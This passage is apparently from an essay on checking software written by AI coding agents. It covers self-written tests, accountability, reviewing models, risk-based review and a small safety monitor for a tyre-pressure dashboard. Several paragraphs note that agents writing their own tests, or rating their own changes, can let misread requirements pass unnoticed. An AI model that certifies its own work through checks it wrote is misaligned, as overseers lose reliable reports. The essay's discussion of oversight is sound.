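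By October, according to Seemann, Martin had pulled back from using this harness of constraints. That doesn't necessarily mean he was reading all the code again, and one programmer's change of mind is weak evidence either way. A more specific weakness of the original approach is that most of the constraints concern correctness, so they wouldn't reveal that 192 kPa was a guess, whoever wrote the tests. They could be strong evidence that the code meets agreed requirements if people wrote the tests from those requirements, but if the agents wrote the tests too, code based on a misreading could pass every one.

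Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then decided that this was "a knee-jerk reaction from an old programmer". Reading code never caught every mistake, and test writers overlook cases too. Seemann draws an analogy with self-driving cars to argue that a process run entirely by models only has to be better than the human one. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that, but doesn't claim that it has happened yet.

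This is a fair standard for the number of defects, but someone also has to answer for them. Seemann imagines a developer telling a judge that the model wrote the bug, and the judge replying that the developer signed off on the release. In June 2026, Denmark's traffic authority approved Tesla's driver-assistance system on the condition that the human driver remains ultimately responsible. Like that driver, a developer who approves unread code is formally responsible but has little chance to notice a problem in time. The Linux kernel's rule that a human must review and sign off generated code avoids this only if the human actually reviews the code.

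### Should another model do the reviewing?

A model can review every line an agent writes, at any hour, for far less than an engineer's salary. It is good at spotting common faults, such as a missing check or a file left open. This is a clear improvement for a team that would otherwise review nothing.

Code review can miss a program that works but doesn't do what the user intended. An O'Reilly article describes an app that Claude Code wrote in about two minutes to tell its user when to leave home for the bus. The app predicted the wait accurately, but for a bus going in the opposite direction. A human or model reviewer could have read the whole program without seeing anything wrong, because the stop number was valid. Only someone who knew where the user was going could tell that it was the wrong stop.

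The article recommends giving the reviewing model requirements that include a purpose. It also recommends listing what the software must never do, which would help with the upload. The author's tool, the Quality Playbook, used complaints and discussions from users of Gson, a Google library for reading data, to work out how Gson should treat empty values. It then found that Gson accepted duplicate entries if the first one was empty. The author read the proposed fix before submitting it, and Google's project accepted it. The requirement came from users, so it was independent of the faulty code.

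The tool also drafts requirements from the code itself, which could turn a bug into a requirement. The article claims that about half of all security defects can't be detected without knowing the code's intent. Its evidence for "half" is mainly a 2006 book and tests of older analysis tools. A 2024 study it cites as confirmation found that five tools together missed 22% of commits that introduced vulnerabilities, although most of their warnings in vulnerable code were irrelevant to the real problem. The general point is sound, but "half" is much too precise. The author has also applied for a patent on parts of the method and so has a financial interest in it.

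A reviewing model may also share the writing model's mistakes, so it works best in addition to the human checks that a team can manage. It can raise questions for people, such as which requirement justifies the upload.

### Spending attention where failure would hurt

If people can't read all the code, they have to choose which parts to read. Suppose a team's agents write 5,000 lines a day and its engineers can carefully read 1,000. If the engineers choose lines at random and notice 60% of the faults in what they read, they will find on average 0.2 × 0.6, or 12%, of all the faults.

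Suppose that 800 of the 5,000 lines control warnings and brakes. If the engineers read those first, they find 60% of the faults there. In the remaining time, they read 200 of the other 4,200 lines and find about 3% of the faults in those 4,200. The total number of faults found may not change much, but the faults that reach drivers will be less dangerous.

Aviation's levels and the car industry's ASILs formalise this idea, and ordinary teams can use a simpler version. A change to a menu's colour might need only automated tests, while any change to `check_pressure` would need review by someone who knows about tyres.

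The weakness is that somebody has to rate the consequences first, and that rating can rest on a wrong assumption, as it did with MCAS. The House Transportation Committee's final report describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unintended activation and considered the result catastrophic. A team should treat a surprise like that as a reason to change the rating. It also shouldn't let the coding agent rate its own changes, because an agent that misunderstands what a function is for will probably misjudge the consequences of that function failing.

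Rushby suggests concentrating effort another way, by adding a small, separate program that monitors the main one. The monitor checks the main program against a safety rule taken from the original goal rather than from the detailed software requirements. If the main program breaks the rule, the monitor raises an alarm and other systems ignore the main program's output. Because the monitor is simple, people can check it far more thoroughly than the main program.

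For the tyre software, the rule might be that the driver must see some message if the past minute contains low readings and no normal ones. When the flat tyre's failing sensor drops every tenth reading, the main software satisfies both R1 and R3 but shows nothing. The monitor detects a minute of low readings with gaps, finds no message on the dashboard and turns on a fault light. It catches a mistake in the requirements because its rule comes directly from the safety goal.

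A monitor can raise false alarms, and drivers learn to ignore a light that comes on for no reason. It also relies on the same sensor and the same 192 kPa threshold, so it can't correct a bad threshold. But it might need only 20 lines of code, which a tyre engineer and a programmer could go through together in an afternoon, even if the agent writes thousands of lines for the rest of the dashboard.
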